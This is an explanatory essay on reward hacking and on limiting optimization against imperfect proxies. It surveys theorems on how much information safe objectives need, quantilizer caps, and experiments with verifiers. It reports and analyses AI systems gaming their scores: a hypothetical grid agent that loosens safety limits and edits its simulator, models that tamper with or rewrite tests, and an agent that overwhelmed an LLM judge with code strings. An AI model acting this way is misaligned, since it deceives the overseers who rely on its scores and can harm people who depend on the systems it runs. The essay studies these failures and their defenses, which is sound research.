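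Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is far below the contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold between the two. An agent that deliberately minimized the true reward could do even worse, but they are concerned with a competent, indifferent agent.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping the number of outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to do this much damage, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. A designer could rule out this failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible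 failures to list in advance.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to stay above the safety threshold. With V for the threshold and v for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, the bound is

information ≥ (1/p) · [ V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ].

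Here p is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that each outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0), and only one in 1,000 is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before learning which group that is. The agent then chooses the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest.

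For this choice to be safe half the time, the proxy needs about 4 bits of information about each group. Any of the 1,000 groups might be the attainable one, so the proxy needs about 4,000 bits in total. In the formula, the bracketed term is the 4 bits per group, and 1/p is the number of groups. In effect, the designer has to specify in advance a safe choice for every situation the agent might encounter.

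If the chance of attaining any particular outcome were one in a billion, the same calculation would give 4 billion bits. Each comparison's label carries at most one bit, so a designer who chose pairs without knowing the rewards would need at least 4 billion comparisons, over 10,000 times as many as Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset contains.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. An outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits in a full description. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough to find one. Finding one would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare. That could be true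 among raw records, nearly all of which are gibberish, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

### The right amount of capability

If a safe proxy needs more information than anyone can supply, the remaining option in this model is to constrain the agent. Marklund and colleagues have the agent balance expected proxy reward against KL divergence from a base distribution, with a parameter λ that sets the optimization pressure. The base distribution is an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone with no information about the environment or the true reward.

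Goldilocks' Law is a theorem that for any amount of information above zero, however small, some proxy with no more than that amount and some λ above zero give a better expected result than the contemporary value. It requires only that the policies in the base sometimes differ in how well they really perform.

Suppose one of two policies has a true value of 0.4 and the other 0.6, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives an expected value of 0.5. If a crude proxy and mild optimization pressure raise the chance of choosing the better policy to 55%, the expected value rises to 0.51. The agent gets this improvement without searching hard enough to find an extreme outcome.

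The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it gives no way to find either, and the improvement may be as small as in this example. It also doesn't apply to every proxy a developer might already have. For example, a proxy that ranked the two policies in the wrong order would do harm at any pressure above zero.

### Which assumptions could a critic reject?

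The most questionable assumption may be that the objective stays fixed. Most of the 4,000 bits in the simplified case go to situations that never arise. A designer who could wait until the attainable group was known would need only 4 bits. Marklund and colleagues accept this point and propose learning preferences continuously. The designer could react to the agent's behavior, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer preferences from its surroundings. They leave open when this is enough to avert catastrophe. At a minimum, people would have to recognize a bad plan before the agent had carried it out.

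A critic could also reject objectives that depend only on outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover training a system to imitate human actions, because that training evaluates the actions directly. But outcome-based rewards are attractive mainly because the designer needn't know how to reach the goal. A designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing the cure, whereas training it to imitate people who don't know the cure wouldn't produce one.

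Developers usually stop training before full optimization and deploy a model whose weights no longer change. Marklund and colleagues say that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an outcome-based objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they consider when frozen systems are safe to be one of the most important open questions.

The theorem also treats rewards as independent across outcomes, so learning about one outcome gives no information about another. A second version relaxes this by making rewards identical within clusters of similar outcomes. This may reduce the required information, because the designer needs a contingency plan for clusters instead of single outcomes. There is no reduction if similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, since reaching the cluster is then as difficult as reaching any one member. Rewards are still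 independent between clusters, but reward models in practice learn features that carry over to very different responses, so the independence assumption probably makes the required information look larger than it is.

A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces the two reference values with a baseline value and an orthogonal value. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The orthogonal value, used to measure the degree of harm, is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences.

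The current world does have such a connection, because people have spent a long time improving it and evolved to like conditions that were already there, such as the amount of oxygen in the air. The closer an agent's performance comes to the orthogonal value, the more of these benefits it has undone. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 95 has undone a twentieth of them.

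In the reward-model experiments, a gold reward below that of the reference policy means that optimization made the answers worse than no optimization would have, which corresponds roughly to falling below the baseline. It doesn't measure whether optimization has undone what people have built. A chatbot that returns gibberish wastes a user's time, but the same kind of error by the software agent on the electricity grid could cause a blackout. As systems act on more of the world, the same drop in gold reward may have much more serious consequences.

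### A temporary cap or a lasting one?

Gillen sees a cap as a way to gain time. He wants a softly optimizing assistant that can run experiments or solve mathematical problems for alignment researchers, without anyone having to specify all of human values. The assistant would help find a more permanent solution, which people could then use to build a more powerful system. He thinks the assistant's caution should generalize more easily than a full account of values, because the rule can be as simple as becoming less certain the further a situation is from the training data.

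This plan works only if a capped system is capable enough to make real progress on the objective. By Gillen's rough guide, which he warns against trusting too much, a quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions and q = 0.001 is about as capable as the best of 1,000 people. Work that only one attempt in a billion would achieve needs a q of about one in a billion, and the quantilizer guarantee then allows up to a billionfold increase in expected harm. If the research is that difficult, the cap would have to be almost as loose as the one people hoped to avoid.

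The capped system might also build a successor without a cap. A quantilizer limits how it selects its own actions, but one of those actions could be to write a program that maximizes. Gillen's best guess at a solution is to penalize plans that gain much more power than the quantilizer would be expected to have. One reply to his proposal is that some quantilizing agents can be stable, in that they don't build uncapped successors.

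Others hold that some cap must remain as long as the objective is imperfect. The theorem on safe objectives supports this for a fixed proxy and a fully capable agent. Aouad and colleagues cite another reason, a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others about unhackable proxies, which can never rise while the true reward falls. Apart from trivial cases, a proxy has this property only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Almost any remaining mistake therefore means that the proxy ranks some policy above a better one. A proxy with mistakes can still be safe if something keeps the system away from those policies, but any such restriction is a form of cap.

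The cap need not always be tight. A proxy might misrank only policies that no realistic training would reach. The limits of the training method would then serve as the cap. In practice, people disagree about whether growing capability will make those policies reachable.

The most optimistic position is that reward models will improve with the same computing power that strengthens optimization. Larger reward models withstood more optimization in the experiments with GPT-3, and larger judges mostly produced better stories. If larger models and more data can remove the remaining errors, developers can keep loosening the cap on optimization and may eventually stop needing one. But if the errors come from qualities that labelers never see, larger reward models will reproduce them more faithfully. Developers can't use past improvements to tell which case they are in when the gold reward is itself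 a model with the same blind spots.

### Can a series of small loosenings go wrong?

Even developers who accept a cap on optimization may loosen it too quickly, because each increase looks harmless. As available optimization grows, the problem becomes harder to notice, since a better proxy can hide the damage caused by a cap that is too loose.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose the gold reward follows the best-of-n formula with a = 1, and the cap starts at the peak, d = 2. With each release, the developer raises the cap by 10%, while improvements to the proxy move the peak out by 5%.

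| Release | Cap | Peak | True reward at the cap | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 2.32 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 3.54 | 2.68 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 5.19 | 3.26 | 1.06 | 1.63 |
| 15 | 8.35 | 4.16 | −0.04 | 2.08 |

True performance improves with each of the first six releases, even though the cap is past the peak in all of them. A developer who compares each release with the previous one sees steady progress and has no obvious reason to stop. By the fifteenth release, the outputs are slightly worse than they would be with no optimization, even though the proxy is better than ever.

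Gillen's remedy is to derive the limit from the proxy's measured error. In this example, that limit would rise by only 5% per release, the same rate as the peak. Another remedy is to test each new proxy at both the new cap and the previous release's cap. From the second release onward, the old cap does better. The difference is only 0.01 at first and could disappear in the noise, but by the sixth release the old cap gives 1.29 instead of 1.20. This test requires a trustworthy measure of true performance and a developer willing to tighten the cap again after a bad result.

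### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers have already removed a cap on optimization. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by checking each answer, for example by comparing a solution to a math problem with the known answer. If the check captures everything the developer wants, a cap is unnecessary.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language models dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The penalty slows training and may not improve performance, as Gao and colleagues found for a learned reward model. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving it out risks reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task properly) when the score comes from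 a learned reward model or a language model judge.

Dropping the penalty makes sense if better proxies and tighter caps are substitutes and the check is as good as it looks. Small flaws in a check can do serious harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks with exact rewards for both the final decision and the reasons behind it, then trains models with seven verifiers that each corrupt one stage of the scoring. Because every output has an exact reward, the experiment can directly measure the harm from a flaw. Training with one flawed verifier lowered the true reward in every replication run compared with training on exact rewards, and the drop was statistically significant in most runs. Models exploited a differently built verifier even more.

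An exact check can also measure the wrong thing. When a user asks for a reply with a certain format or length, a program can verify that requirement and still pass a useless reply. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier remedies that add a learned reward model or have a language model check whether the reply fulfills the intent of the request. These remedies improve the proxy instead of restoring the cap. They also require another model during training, which uses more memory and computation and can make its own mistakes.

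An agent trained for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in a changing simulated environment, found such a mistake. In search tasks, the agent normally had to write a single answer, which a language model judged. During training, the agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its answers, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a general check on the style of answers stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in the follow-up experiments. The developers now also test the verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict.

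That repair was quick because the exploit was obvious and the developers were looking at the outputs. The case supports the view that developers don't need a cap on optimization as long as they find flaws in the verifier faster than training exploits them. But it involves only one verifier and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence that developers will usually find flaws that quickly.

### Rare cheating can spread within a small budget

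*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a model needs little prior exposure to cheating for reinforcement learning to amplify it. Its models can earn reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the code that tests the solution. Before reinforcement learning, some of them were trained on synthetic examples, about 1% of which involved cheating. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the large models trained on these examples were cheating almost 100% of the time, and the proxy reward rose while the true reward collapsed. Base models that had not seen the examples did not do this. The trained models also cheated on coding tasks outside their training.

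A KL budget would be a weak defense here. If a reference policy cheats in 1.2% of its answers, a policy that always cheats but is otherwise unchanged is only 4.4 nats away. Even a budget of 1 nat would let the cheating rate rise to about 37%. When the reference policy already uses the exploit, training can therefore make it much more common with little KL divergence, however precisely the developer measures the distance. Removing the cheating examples, or making the test code impossible to change, would address the cause.

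Keeping a penalty doesn't guarantee safety with a bad proxy either. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. They deliberately left out correctness and kept a KL penalty with weight 0.02. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

Most of this fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%, because the model wrote until it reached the length limit, which cut off the final line containing its answer. It was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, so it may have kept the ability to answer. A reward for answering in the required format might have prevented much of the damage. The experiment shows that a cap doesn't protect if it is too loose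 for the proxy, but it doesn't show what a heavier penalty would have done.

Ackermann and colleagues propose limiting how sensitive the reward is to small changes in the policy, instead of how far the policy moves. During training, they subtract a multiple of the squared gradient, which measures how quickly the proxy reward changes as the model's weights change. This favors broad plateaus of high reward over narrow peaks.

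Two nearly identical answers should have nearly identical true rewards. If the proxy gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, so narrow peaks in the proxy's scores are more likely to be errors. For example, unusual formatting might confuse a judge into giving a wrong answer a high score that disappears when the formatting changes slightly.

In one of their experiments, a small model learned school mathematics from a language-model judge that had access to the correct answers. The gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge and the true reward collapsed. Penalizing the gradient prevented the collapse. The method also did better than a KL penalty in their experiments with human feedback and rule-based rewards. Its theory is less secure because it assumes continuous actions, while language models choose among discrete tokens. The method also offers no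 protection against a broad plateau where the proxy is consistently wrong, as it would be if labelers all shared a mistake.

### When the system works against the scorer

The reward-model experiments were not designed to capture cheating such as a model editing its own tests. Gao and colleagues warned that such behavior might break their trends, perhaps suddenly, and noted that earlier work on other reinforcement learning tasks had found abrupt transitions in some settings.

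Coding agents now have simple ways to manipulate their scores. *Countdown-Code* cites reports of agents rewriting test cases, faking outputs or changing the definition of the problem. The reports come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and from other researchers. These actions exploit the procedure that produces the score, whereas an overlong summary only exploits a reward model's poor judgment of length.

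These reports partly support the warning. Rewriting a test shows that a system can interfere with how its score is produced, but ordinary reinforcement learning can reward this behavior even if the system has no goals of its own. The reports also don't measure how the true reward changes with optimization strength, so they can't show whether the old curves still hold.

Extrapolating those curves is risky because a capable system's outputs may not get worse gradually. It could perform well until it discovers how the scorer works, then switch to an exploit within a few training steps. A developer who tested the cap on a weaker model, or on the same model before the discovery, would have seen no sign of a peak at that point.

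Limiting what a system can access may work better here than limiting how strongly it optimizes. A developer can stop an agent from rewriting tests by denying it write access, and this protection doesn't weaken with longer training unless the agent finds a way around it. Access limits would not have stopped the agent in *Gaia2*, because it attacked the judge through its answers, which the judge had to read in order to score.
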